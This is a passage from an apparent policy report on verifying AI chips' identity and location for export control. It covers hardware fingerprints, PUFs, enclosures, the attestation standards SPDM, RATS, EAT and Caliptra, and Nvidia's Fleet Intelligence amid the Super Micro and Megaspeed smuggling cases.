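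Registration would then become a burden. Recording each seed takes eight runs of 2.9 seconds, or about 23 seconds. Recording enough seeds to use one a week for five years would take under two hours per chip. But the IAPS design sends 20 challenges in each check, and recording a different seed for each challenge would occupy each chip for about 33 hours before it left the factory.

The stored results also have to stay secret, because anyone who stole the database of seeds and fingerprints could use a decoy server to answer for every chip in it. A verifier that uses signatures needs only the chips' public keys, which wouldn't help a thief impersonate them.

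### A 2.9-second answer

The fingerprint does worst at location checks, which need an answer that takes a short and predictable time. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% variation in that time would add 2,900 km to the distance bound, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An owner who made the program run 0.9% faster, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, could move the GPU from one city to the other without delaying the reply.

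Tee and Happel do not report how much the running time varies. If it varied by about 0.35%, as the five-second puzzle did on an idle T4, the uncertainty would be 10 ms, or 1,000 km. To keep the uncertainty to 100 km, the running time would have to be predictable to about one part in 2,900.

Separating the timed exchange from the slow one, as Brands and Chaum did with signatures, wouldn't solve this, because the quick replies would need a secret inside the chip, and the fingerprint is meant to replace that secret. A shorter race might help, but it would probably give the verifier less information to tell chips apart.

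Tee and Happel also leave open whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same as the chip ages, after shipping or a restart, and at different temperatures. They suggest correcting for predictable changes or recording fingerprints under a range of conditions, which would lengthen registration further. Alpay and Alpay found that a different timing fingerprint was very stable on one RTX 5090 GPU during six hours of heavy use. This is encouraging evidence that the fingerprint withstands load, but little evidence that it would stay stable over five years. They also distinguished two GPUs with perfect accuracy, but these were different models with different numbers of processing units, so the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

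Simulation may be the hardest problem. Before moving the chip, the owner can run the program on it with millions of seeds, then try to build software that predicts the answers to new ones. If that software is accurate and fast enough, a decoy can run it. Tee and Happel propose having friendly attackers repeatedly try to find such shortcuts. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and holding some back, so that an owner never knows which will come next. But a reserve program works only if somebody recorded the chip's answers to it before the sale.

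### Keys that exist only while the power is on

A physically unclonable function (PUF) also uses manufacturing differences, but turns them into an ordinary private key. The most common type uses memory cells, which each settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Tiny imperfections make most cells settle the same way every time. The chip calculates its key from a group of these cells and loses the key when the power goes off, so a laboratory examining a switched-off chip finds no stored key.

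A few cells will settle differently each time the chip starts, and one wrong bit produces a completely different key, so the chip has to correct the errors. A simple method stores each bit of the key in five cells and uses the majority value. If each cell has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. But a 256-bit key would still have at least one wrong bit at about a quarter of start-ups, so real designs need stronger error correction.

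A PUF avoids the fingerprint's timing problem because once the chip has the key, it signs each nonce as usual. The verifier also needs only the public key, so it has no secret database to protect. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the key still travels through the chip's wiring during use, where an attacker with the right equipment could read it. A PUF also wouldn't stop malicious firmware from misusing the key.

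They describe a variant that makes this attack harder by deriving the key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the walls of an enclosure around the chip. Anyone who cuts through the wall to reach the wiring changes the mesh and destroys the key. This works without a battery. However, generating the key may take seconds, so the enclosure might react too slowly to an attack on a running chip unless it also has faster sensors.

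### Sealed enclosures with a second processor

In the sealed enclosure mentioned earlier, a second processor would answer the landmarks for the AI chip. This design belongs to a group of proposals called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The second processor would also hold the key. Its response times should be steady because it has little else to do.

A separate processor is also easier to trust than a whole GPU because it can be simple enough for the designer to publish the complete design, which Nvidia is unlikely to do for its GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an enclosure could contain three such processors, each from a different manufacturer. The processors would compare results and decide by majority.

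The cheaper kind of enclosure is tamper-evident, which means an inspector can see if somebody has opened it. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals and cameras this way. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they doubt that an owner could do this to a large share of the chips in a data centre without being noticed.

A tamper-responding enclosure acts without an inspector. Its sensors monitor the walls, and if somebody breaks in, it erases the key and could also permanently disable the AI chip. The sensors need a battery because a thief could otherwise unplug the chip before opening the enclosure. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the circuit that responds to tampering is separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely. This removes much of the objection to kill switches, although a faulty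 sensor could still destroy a legitimate owner's chip.

Such enclosures already protect small cryptographic computers. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale in April 2025 that had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. IBM and Private Machines sell them, and nobody has publicly broken one, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

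AI chips are much harder to enclose. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. Hardware also fails often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Technicians couldn't open a sealed rack to replace failed chips, so it would need spares inside. Enclosing each chip separately makes replacement easier but requires more design work for every new chip model.

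Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the protection into new chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is roughly four to eight years. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be quicker, and replacing the server's network card with a secure version might be quicker still, because other manufacturers can supply one. But added parts are easier to remove than built-in ones, and owners who have already smuggled their chips won't bring them in to be modified.

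### Revoking a stolen key

Nvidia can already revoke a GPU's certificate, after which the verifier would reject the decoy's signatures. But Nvidia would first have to find out that somebody had stolen the key. The verifier might notice the same key in two countries if the real GPU and the decoy both answered, but the smuggler can keep the real GPU offline. The evidence would then have to come from elsewhere. An inspector might find only a server in Malaysia where there should be 1,000 GPUs, or a researcher might see the identifier of a "Malaysian" GPU on a monitoring page in China, as Lava did with the B300s.

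Revocation works well for a handful of stolen keys. If a software method exposes the keys of a whole generation, the verifier can't distinguish genuine chips from decoys, and revoking every certificate would make honest owners' chips fail verification too. New firmware could not replace an H100's identity key, because the key is stored in the chip's fuses. Honest owners would have to rely on inspections until they replaced their chips.

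Chuang and colleagues recommend that users of confidential computing accept only processors in places known to be secure, and they report that some services have begun verifying location. This is sensible for a customer choosing a cloud company, but it is circular for export controls, because a stolen key would defeat the location check as well.

### Which smugglers each method would stop

The methods protect against different things, and only some of them can help with chips that vendors have already sold:

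| Method | Whom it stops | Chips already sold? | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fingerprint | A covert smuggler who has copied the key but can't simulate the chip | Yes, if an inspector registers them first | 24 H200s, with nobody trying to cheat |
| PUF | An attacker who can read a stored key but not one in use | Only if the vendor can find a suitable source of differences in the existing hardware | Memory-cell versions are well established, but a mesh for AI chips is still a proposal |
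| Tamper-evident enclosure | A covert owner who expects inspections | Yes, with the owner's cooperation | Long use of seals and cameras in nuclear monitoring |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Covert and many open attackers, but probably not the best-equipped states | Possibly, as an addition to the server | Certified for small devices, not for AI chips that need heavy cooling |
| Revocation | Anyone whose stolen key the verifier has identified | Yes | Already part of Nvidia's attestation service |

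A shell company that plans to disappear is a problem for tamper-evident enclosures, because the company and the chips would be gone before an inspector could look at the seals. But the company would still need a decoy to keep passing the verifier's checks, and somebody would have to run that decoy at the registered site, where an inspector could find it.

Fingerprints are more promising for inspections than for remote checks. An inspector on site doesn't need to time the answer to the millisecond, so the 2.9 seconds hardly matter. The inspector could run the program with seeds recorded before the sale and confirm that each GPU is the one in the registry, even if somebody had copied its key. The same test could identify a GPU that investigators seized in another country after a smuggler had removed its labels, provided that the fingerprint had not changed during the journey.

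## One format for several vendors

A smuggler who can't get Nvidia GPUs past a location check can look for unchecked chips from another maker. Proposals for "vendor-standardised" verification are meant to close this gap, but the term can have two meanings. One vendor may use the same scheme for all its products, as with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for the company's GPUs. Or several vendors may agree on common formats, so that one verifier can check any of their chips.

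### What a shared format saves

Suppose four verifiers want to check chips from five vendors. If every vendor has its own format, the verifiers need 20 programs, one for each pairing. With a shared format, each vendor writes one program to produce reports and each verifier writes one to read them, for a total of nine.

The same problem arises inside a single server. The Trusted Computing Group notes that disk controllers, graphics accelerators and other parts often come from different suppliers, each with its own root of trust and its own system for checking it. Monfared and colleagues list mixed accelerators and the lack of standard measurement interfaces among the obstacles to monitoring GPUs.

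Auditing also gets cheaper. The Trusted Computing Group proposes that a vendor undergo one vetted audit that all cloud customers can rely on. Reviewers who have studied a shared protocol for one vendor can reuse most of that work for the next.

A design flaw in a shared protocol affects every vendor. Separate protocols would confine a flaw to one company, but Nvidia dominates the market, so a flaw in its protocol alone would still expose most controlled chips. Vendors can also share a format without sharing code. If each writes its own program to produce the same messages, a programming mistake in one will usually not appear in the others.

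### SPDM: the exchange between server and chip

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a set of messages with which one part of a computer checks another, such as a server's processor checking a GPU. DMTF, an industry association, maintains it. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) sets out version 1.4, and ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) turned the SPDM specifications into an international standard. A full exchange runs as follows:

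1. The server asks which versions of SPDM the chip supports and chooses one they share.
2. It asks what the chip can do, for instance whether it can report measurements.
3. It lists the cryptographic methods it knows, and the chip selects from them.
4. It fetches the chip's certificate chain, unless it already has a copy.
5. It sends a challenge containing a nonce, and the chip signs its answer.
6. It requests measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, which the chip can also sign.
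7. The two sides may then set up an encrypted session.

The signature methods include SM2, a Chinese national standard, as well as methods common in the West and newer ones intended to resist quantum computers. One verifier could therefore check both an American chip and a Chinese chip, each following its own country's cryptographic rules.

However, a chip that "supports SPDM" may not be able to sign anything, because DMTF requires only the first three steps and some error handling. A law or a purchase contract would therefore have to name the optional messages it needs.

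SPDM's time limits are also far too loose for measuring distance. A chip may take up to 100 ms to answer a request that needs no cryptography, and light in fibre could make a round trip of 10,000 km in that time. For signed answers, each chip declares its own limit as a power of two, in microseconds:

| Exponent the chip declares | Longest time for a signed answer | Distance this could add at fibre speed |
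|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 ms | 102 km |
| 14 | 16.4 ms | 1,638 km |
| 17 | 131 ms | 13,107 km |

These exponents are examples, and the times are upper limits. A real chip may be much faster and steadier. But a chip that needs longer than its limit can still comply by replying that it isn't ready and specifying when the server should ask again. A chip also doesn't have to handle two requests at once, so a landmark's challenge could fail because the owner's monitoring software was already querying the GPU.

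Vendors could build a timed check on SPDM by completing the first four steps before the landmark starts its clock, so that it times only the signed challenge. They would need to agree on a maximum signing time and publish each model's minimum. SPDM also lets vendors define their own messages, which could carry a shorter challenge. But if each vendor defined a different one, verifiers would again have to write separate software for each.

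DMTF's *libspdm* is a public reference implementation of SPDM versions 1.0 to 1.4. It lets outsiders test a chip without asking the vendor for software. But a vendor that copies it into firmware also copies its bugs, so the same flaw can appear in several vendors' chips.

### RATS: who does what

SPDM covers the exchange with the chip, but someone still has to judge the answers and act on them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on remote attestation called RATS. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, gave the parties common names and kept the model independent of any processor design or protocol. Applied to an Nvidia GPU, the main roles are:

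| Role | Task | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about a device | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | Nvidia, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the values to compare with the evidence | Nvidia |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | Nvidia's service or the customer's own software |
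| Relying party | Acts on the result | A hospital choosing a cloud server, or BIS enforcing a licence |

Nvidia can therefore hold three of the five roles. Naming the roles separately makes it easier to see which ones another organisation could take over.

Reference values are the least settled part. They were outside the IETF group's remit when it wrote the architecture, so a draft listed in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* adds guidance on them, but it doesn't define a message format. Nvidia's networking processors use CoRIM, a separate proposal for such a format.

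A common format should allow more than exact matches. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an IETF standard from April 2025 by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, allows reference values that support any kind of comparison. For example, a vendor could specify a minimum firmware version or list several acceptable settings. A verifier could then accept the repaired state of a Hopper GPU that has turned off faulty memory channels, instead of reporting a mismatch.

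### The Entity Attestation Token

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a signed message made up of named pieces of information called "claims". It can carry evidence from the chip to the verifier or a result from the verifier to the relying party. A short token might contain a nonce, a device identifier, the manufacturer's number and a firmware version.

Several of its claims would be useful in export control. The device identifier has to be permanent and unique across all manufacturers, so a chip registry could use it for every vendor's products. Tokens can also contain other tokens, so a server can pass on separately signed reports from eight GPUs. The debugging claim has five levels, from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently". They show whether a chip's debugging functions have been off since it started or are only off now, in which case someone may have tampered with the chip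 earlier.

These definitions specify what each claim means but not how secure it must be. Lundblade and colleagues say that a device identifier must not change, for example, but not how well a device must prevent someone from changing it. They also don't require any claim to appear in every token, and software must ignore claims it doesn't recognise unless a particular application requires otherwise. Two vendors could therefore issue valid tokens with almost no fields in common, and an older verifier could ignore a new location claim and approve a chip that had failed the location check.

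The remedy is a profile, a document that specifies which claims and cryptographic methods a particular use needs. AI accelerator vendors would all need to accept the same one.

### Is the location field only a self-report?

The token's location claim gives latitude and longitude and may add altitude, accuracy, speed and the time of the reading. When the chip or its server fills in the claim, the location is self-reported and may be hours old, saved from the last contact with a satellite.

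A verifier may also add to its result information that it has calculated or looked up, so it could fill the same field with a position calculated from timed replies. The field alone doesn't show which method produced the coordinates, so the recipient has to know the verifier's rules.

For a timed result, the recipient would need a fuller record:

| Part of the record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Chip identifier and nonce | Tie the result to one chip and one challenge |
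| Landmark's identity and position | Fix the centre of the circle |
| Round-trip time and the signing time subtracted | Let others recalculate the bound |
| Signal speed or calibration used | Show whether a private fibre line could defeat the check |
| Landmark's signature | Vouch for the timing, which the chip cannot do |
| Area in which the chip could be | Support the final conclusion |

Suppose a landmark in central Singapore receives a reply after 3.2 ms, of which 1.2 ms was spent on signing. The remaining 2 ms round trip, at fibre speed, puts the chip within 200 km. That rules out China but not parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, since Johor Bahru in Malaysia is only about 20 km away. A format that could only name the chip's country could not record this result correctly, so it would also need a way to express "not in China".

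Standards writers have begun to address location, partly because of data-residency rules. *The Proximate Location Claim* (Mandyam, 2024) proposed a claim for one device's position relative to another, which is closer to what a landmark measures. The draft expired, and the token standard was published without the claim.

Richardson (2026), in *Geographic Attestation Results*, proposes a common way for a verifier to report its conclusion, whatever method produced the evidence. An earlier version, Richardson (2025), explains that relying parties usually need to know only whether the device is in the right place, and that coordinates reveal more than that. The RATS group had not adopted the draft by September 2026. In the group's mailing-list thread *what/where to work o geographic/positional remote attestation*, a participant suggested adding claims about energy and cooling, and having verifiers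 and auditors issue all the claims by their own methods. This division of labour would let several ways of locating a chip share one format, but somebody would still have to standardise the timed check.

IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), another draft, has a trusted "location anchor host" produce location evidence, and defines this host separately from the machine that runs the customer's work. For AI chips, this approach would need proof that the anchor and the GPU are in the same place. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as any check that times the server instead of the GPU.

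### Caliptra: an open root of trust

Chips that use the same message format can still differ in how well they protect the key that signs the messages. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is an open hardware design for a root of trust that any company can build into its own chips. It measures the first firmware to run and derives the chip's keys using DICE, which makes the keys depend on the firmware.

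Anyone can study Caliptra's circuit description and firmware, whereas Nvidia's GPU firmware is closed. A buyer still can't see whether the factory built the published circuit, or whether the rest of the chip gives an attacker a way around it. Each manufacturer is still responsible for putting secrets into the fuses and destroying any copies. If many vendors adopt Caliptra, a flaw in its permanent code could affect them all, and no update could remove it from chips already sold.

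### Which vendors support the formats?

Engineers from the main American chip companies, and from two Chinese companies that design AI accelerators, helped write these documents:

| Company | Contributed to | Signed reports or remote checks described so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | SPDM, Trusted Computing Group's overview | GPUs from the H100 onwards |
| AMD | SPDM | Server processors |
| Intel | SPDM, RATS architecture, Trusted Computing Group's overview | Server processors |
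| Google | SPDM, Trusted Computing Group's overview | Chips in its own data centres |
| Alibaba | SPDM | None |
| Huawei | RATS architecture, Trusted Computing Group's overview | None |

Nvidia's accelerators are the best documented. The H100 and its driver use SPDM to set up their encrypted connection. Other vendors' contributions to a standard show interest, but not that their accelerators use it. The standards don't list compliant products, and the Trusted Computing Group reports that new accelerators support SPDM but doesn't name any. This evidence isn't enough to rank AMD's Instinct, Intel's Gaudi, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend chips.

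A buyer or regulator with access to a chip could check directly whether it supports SPDM. The second step of the exchange returns a list of the chip's capabilities, and the next steps test whether it can prove its identity. Published results for each accelerator model would be more useful than a vendor's general statement of support.

### Who should run the verifier and the landmarks?

Nvidia already has the certificates, the reference values and a working verification service, so it could probably run the checks at the lowest cost. But it also sells the chips, and it can lose a customer when a check fails. Nvidia has sometimes ignored its own block list, so this conflict of interest is not just theoretical. AMD would also not want a competitor to learn where its customers keep their chips. If vendors checked their own chips, Google would be checking TPUs that it makes, owns and runs in its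 own data centres. Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when the vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies.

BIS has nothing to sell and can investigate a suspicious result, but foreign governments have reason to distrust a US agency that keeps a map of their data centres. Accredited auditors would be more acceptable to both sides, but an auditor chosen and paid by the chip's owner has an incentive to be lenient. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce that incentive.

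Open-source code reduces some of the distrust. Anyone with the vendor's root certificate can recheck a signed report months later using different software, so an owner who disputes a verdict on identity or firmware could take the same report to a second verifier.

Nobody can recheck a round-trip time in this way. Published code shows how a landmark should calculate a distance, but not whether its operator recorded the true arrival time. For that, different bodies need to run landmarks near the same site. Suppose that a vendor, a US agency and an auditor approved by the host country each run one, and that one of them lies:

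| Rule for confirming a location | The liar favours a smuggler | The liar targets an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Any one operator is enough | The diverted chip passes | The honest chip passes |
| Two of three must agree | The diverted chip fails | The honest chip passes |
| All three must agree | The diverted chip fails | The honest chip fails |

Requiring two out of three operators to agree is the best rule if at most one is dishonest. The operators should rent from different hosting companies, since a break-in at a shared one could corrupt every measurement. Tripling the later IAPS estimate for landmarks would put the cost at $7.5 million to $37.5 million a year, though only sites with a high risk of smuggling may need three.

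The token format already allows one signed message to contain several nonces, so three verifiers could check a chip's identity and firmware from the same report. The chip should answer timed challenges separately, because if it waited 5 ms for the last nonce before signing, the landmark whose nonce arrived first would overestimate its distance from the chip by up to 500 km.

Separate operators also need different information. The landmarks need the chip's key and their own timings, while the verifier needs the registered address. BIS might receive only a statement that a chip remains outside restricted countries, and learn the exact site if the checks keep failing. To protect privacy, Lundblade and colleagues allow a verifier to alter claims before forwarding them. But BIS would then rely on the verifier's word, so it would need the right to inspect the underlying records.

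## December 2025 to December 2026: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, from optional to required

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia software that data-centre operators install on their servers to monitor their GPUs. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional maintenance tool. A year later it covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia had told specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States that they must use it to show American auditors which chips they had and where. It is the first large deployment of a chip vendor's checks at customers' sites. Nvidia has published far more about how the tool identifies a chip than about how it locates one.

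### The announcement in December 2025

Reuters first reported the software in *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), published in The Star. Nvidia had been demonstrating it privately for some months. An Nvidia official said the software would use the GPUs' confidential-computing features and estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The official compared the precision to that of other internet-based services but gave no figure in kilometres. Reuters took this to mean the software could indicate which country a chip was in.

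A single server in Singapore could rule out China this way but might not distinguish Singapore from Malaysia. Nvidia has not disclosed how many servers it would use, where they are, or how much time it would allow for signing.

Nvidia's own announcement that week, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, described a tool for saving energy and finding faulty parts, and did not mention delay measurements. Nvidia stressed that customers would choose whether to install the software, that the software could not change a GPU's settings, and that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. China's internet regulator had questioned the company about backdoors less than five months earlier, which may explain the emphasis.

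### What the agent collects and what the GPU signs

Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 and offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent collects data on the server, the GPUs, the links between them and the network. The customer sees the results on a dashboard.

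Once a day, or on request, the agent also asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them, and Nvidia's attestation service checks them as it does for confidential computing and returns a pass or a fail. The rest of what the service receives has no such protection:

| Data | Source | Does Nvidia describe a GPU signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature, utilisation, memory use and errors | Monitoring software on the server | No |
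| Driver, operating system and network details | The server | No |
| Measurements of firmware and configuration | The GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| "Compute zone", the site or country of the machine | The customer | No |
| Delay to Nvidia's servers | Not documented | Not disclosed |

The service supports Hopper GPUs, but it checks signed measurements only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Hopper's H100 can sign reports for confidential computing, so the limit is in the service, not the chip. In December 2025, Nvidia was still examining options for Hopper and the older Ampere generation. The installation check in Nvidia's *Usage* guide for the agent also accepts Ampere, although the launch post doesn't list Ampere as supported. Owners of the many H100s and H200s already in data centres abroad could therefore falsify the inventory that the tool provides.

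### Where the location comes from

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes only one kind of location, the compute zone. A new machine appears on the dashboard as "Unassigned", and the customer then assigns it to a zone, which can represent a data centre, a state or a country. The customer can also set the zone from the command line when enrolling the machine, and can change or clear it later. This is convenient for an honest company with sites in several countries, but an auditor would be relying on a location entered by the company being audited.

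Jacobs went further in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writing that the software could pinpoint where each GPU was operating. Nothing in Nvidia's user guide supports that. The company could estimate a location from the agent's internet address, but a virtual private network would hide the real address.

A smuggler could install Blackwell servers in Shenzhen, send their traffic through a VPN in Malaysia and label the compute zone "Kuala Lumpur". The GPUs would pass the daily integrity check because they are genuine and their firmware is unaltered. Their telemetry would look normal because the servers are doing real work, so only the network delay would reveal that they are not in Kuala Lumpur.

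Whether Fleet Intelligence would detect this depends on whether it times the signed reply. The Reuters account suggests that Nvidia was able to combine timing with signing, but Nvidia has not confirmed that the released version does. It also hasn't said whether the GPU signs every timed challenge. If the GPU doesn't, an owner could leave the server in place and move the GPUs undetected.

### The Super Micro case

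Two investigations increased the pressure on Nvidia during 2026. The first concerns the server maker Super Micro. In March, prosecutors charged three people affiliated with the company, including an executive and another senior employee. Prosecutors accuse them of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

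According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, the real servers had already gone to China by the time of the inspection. The defendants allegedly replaced them with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

An inspector who compares stickers with a list would pass such a room. A replica cannot sign a nonce, so asking a few of the machines for a signature would have exposed the scheme. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works and inspect its labels for tampering. They suggest screening a site by serial number, then confirming with a signed reply from a chip that is switched on.

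Fleet Intelligence could help here or make the deception more convincing, depending on how auditors use it. Suppthe real servers are in China, running the agent behind a VPN, while the replicas are in Malaysia. The inspector would find the right serial numbers on the racks, and the dashboard would show busy, healthy GPUs with valid certificates, so the two checks would seem to confirm each other. An inspector who disconnected the network and requested a signature on the spot would expose the deception.

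### The Megaspeed investigation

The other investigation concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer that Nvidia put on a block list in 2025. C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, linked the company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware. By November 2026, authorities in the United States and Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion, which the company denies. The landlord of its Malaysian data centre ended Megaspeed's contract in April and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider.

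Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed that autumn, saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one". But a count only shows what was in the building that day, not what had passed through before or what left afterwards. The Super Micro indictment also alleges that people had prepared machines specifically to be counted.

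Bloomberg then found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to a former Megaspeed executive. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer it did not name, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Sales records could therefore trace the machines to their first buyer, but did not reveal the later move to Shanghai as it happened. Malaysia's trade minister responded by urging Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs.

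### From partner status to a requirement

Jacobs had predicted that an optional tool would do little against smuggling because operators could decline it. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the Chip Security Act, likewise argued that Nvidia already offered location monitoring and that the missing element was "a mandatory, standardized requirement to use it".

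Nvidia first required companies to use Fleet Intelligence in exchange for a commercial benefit. Citing Bloomberg, Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, which get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status. Enrolment was still optional for other customers, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from all users of the software.

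That last arrangement protects customers' privacy, but it is in tension with export law. Avellar and Grunewald write that a chip company is generally liable for a later diversion only if it knew that the reseller intended it. Under BIS guidance, warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and exporters may not deliberately avoid information. A vendor that receives evidence of a chip in the wrong country would have to act on it. This helps enforcement, but it also gives the vendor a reason to prefer that customers keep the data.

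On 30 November, Nvidia announced the wider requirement, which applies to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were where they should be. The same announcement gave the figure of more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

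That is a large trial for this field, where the published fingerprinting test used 24 GPUs. It also covers about as many chips as a developer might use to train a single frontier model. Nvidia has not said how many of the 100,000 are outside the United States, how many are new enough to provide signed measurements through the service, or whether the tool has ever revealed a diverted chip.

The announcement also gave no start date and no method for auditors to verify a location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Press descriptions of the duty also vary. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* says neoclouds must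 provide additional information about where their products are, which a customer could do by filling in the compute zone.

It is also unclear how Nvidia would impose the rule on a company that bought its chips through a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald note that only a few major distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia could require distributors by contract to pass the rule on, but someone would have to check that each reseller had done so.

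Nvidia's strongest sanction is refusing future sales, but it had already blocked shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. While such a halt lasts, a neocloud there has less to lose by ignoring Fleet Intelligence, unless Nvidia makes enrolment a condition for resuming deliveries or support.

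### Huang's testimony

In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang said that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Nvidia's announcement a year earlier had presented the product as a tool for monitoring power budgets, hotspots and failing parts. Huang added that he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together.

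The statement included no results from the tool. On Megaspeed, Huang wrote that he had not believed the company was diverting chips to China, that recent reports had raised further questions, and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. This was more cautious than his earlier claim to have counted every GPU. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That claim is about what Nvidia believed at the time of sale, so it could be true even if a great deal of smuggling went undetected.

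The senators doubted that Nvidia could police itself. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asking whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit. If Congress doesn't trust Nvidia to vet its buyers, it has little reason to accept location reports that only Nvidia can check.

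### Measured against the three design rules

Fleet Intelligence does fairly well on disclosure. Owners install the agent themselves, so they know it is there. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and the project page gives it an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone inspect, change and reuse it. Owners can also save the collected data to a file on their own machine and read it before sending anything. The agent starts the connection to Nvidia's service, so owners don't have to open their firewalls to incoming connections.

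The openness has limits. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide lists a proprietary version of the company's GPU-monitoring software among the agent's required components. The cloud service that receives the data is also Nvidia's. Most importantly for export control, Nvidia has not published its location method, so outsiders can't assess it. An owner can see what data leaves the server but not how Nvidia uses it to judge the server's location.

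Fleet Intelligence also sends much more data than a location check needs, including records that can show how much spare capacity a company has. Nvidia runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so a neocloud may be sending this information to a competitor. When the tool was optional, a company could weigh that risk against the benefit of finding faults early. A mandatory version would be easier to justify if it left those records out.

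The design satisfies the graceful-failure rule at the chip level. Nvidia says nobody can use the tool to disable a GPU, and the agent only reads data. A customer can remove a machine from the service with one command. The GPU then keeps working, but the agent stops reporting. Nvidia's guide suggests doing this when retiring a machine or fixing a login problem. A smuggler could use the same command to stop the reporting before moving a machine.

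Nvidia has not said how long a machine may go without reporting, who would contact its owner, or whether the owner could appeal before losing partner status or deliveries. Those decisions may fall to the new chief compliance officer. According to Engadget, Nvidia originally planned for the officer to report to a board committee, but the officer will now report to Huang and the board. The officer could therefore be deciding whether to suspend a valuable customer while answering partly to the executive responsible for sales.

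Fleet Intelligence helps least with common formats. It can export data in formats that ordinary monitoring programs read, but its agent works only with Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia's service performs the integrity check. A neocloud that also rents out AMD chips would need another tool for them. Nvidia could reduce the problem by publishing a standard format for the audit record and letting other organisations run the verifier.

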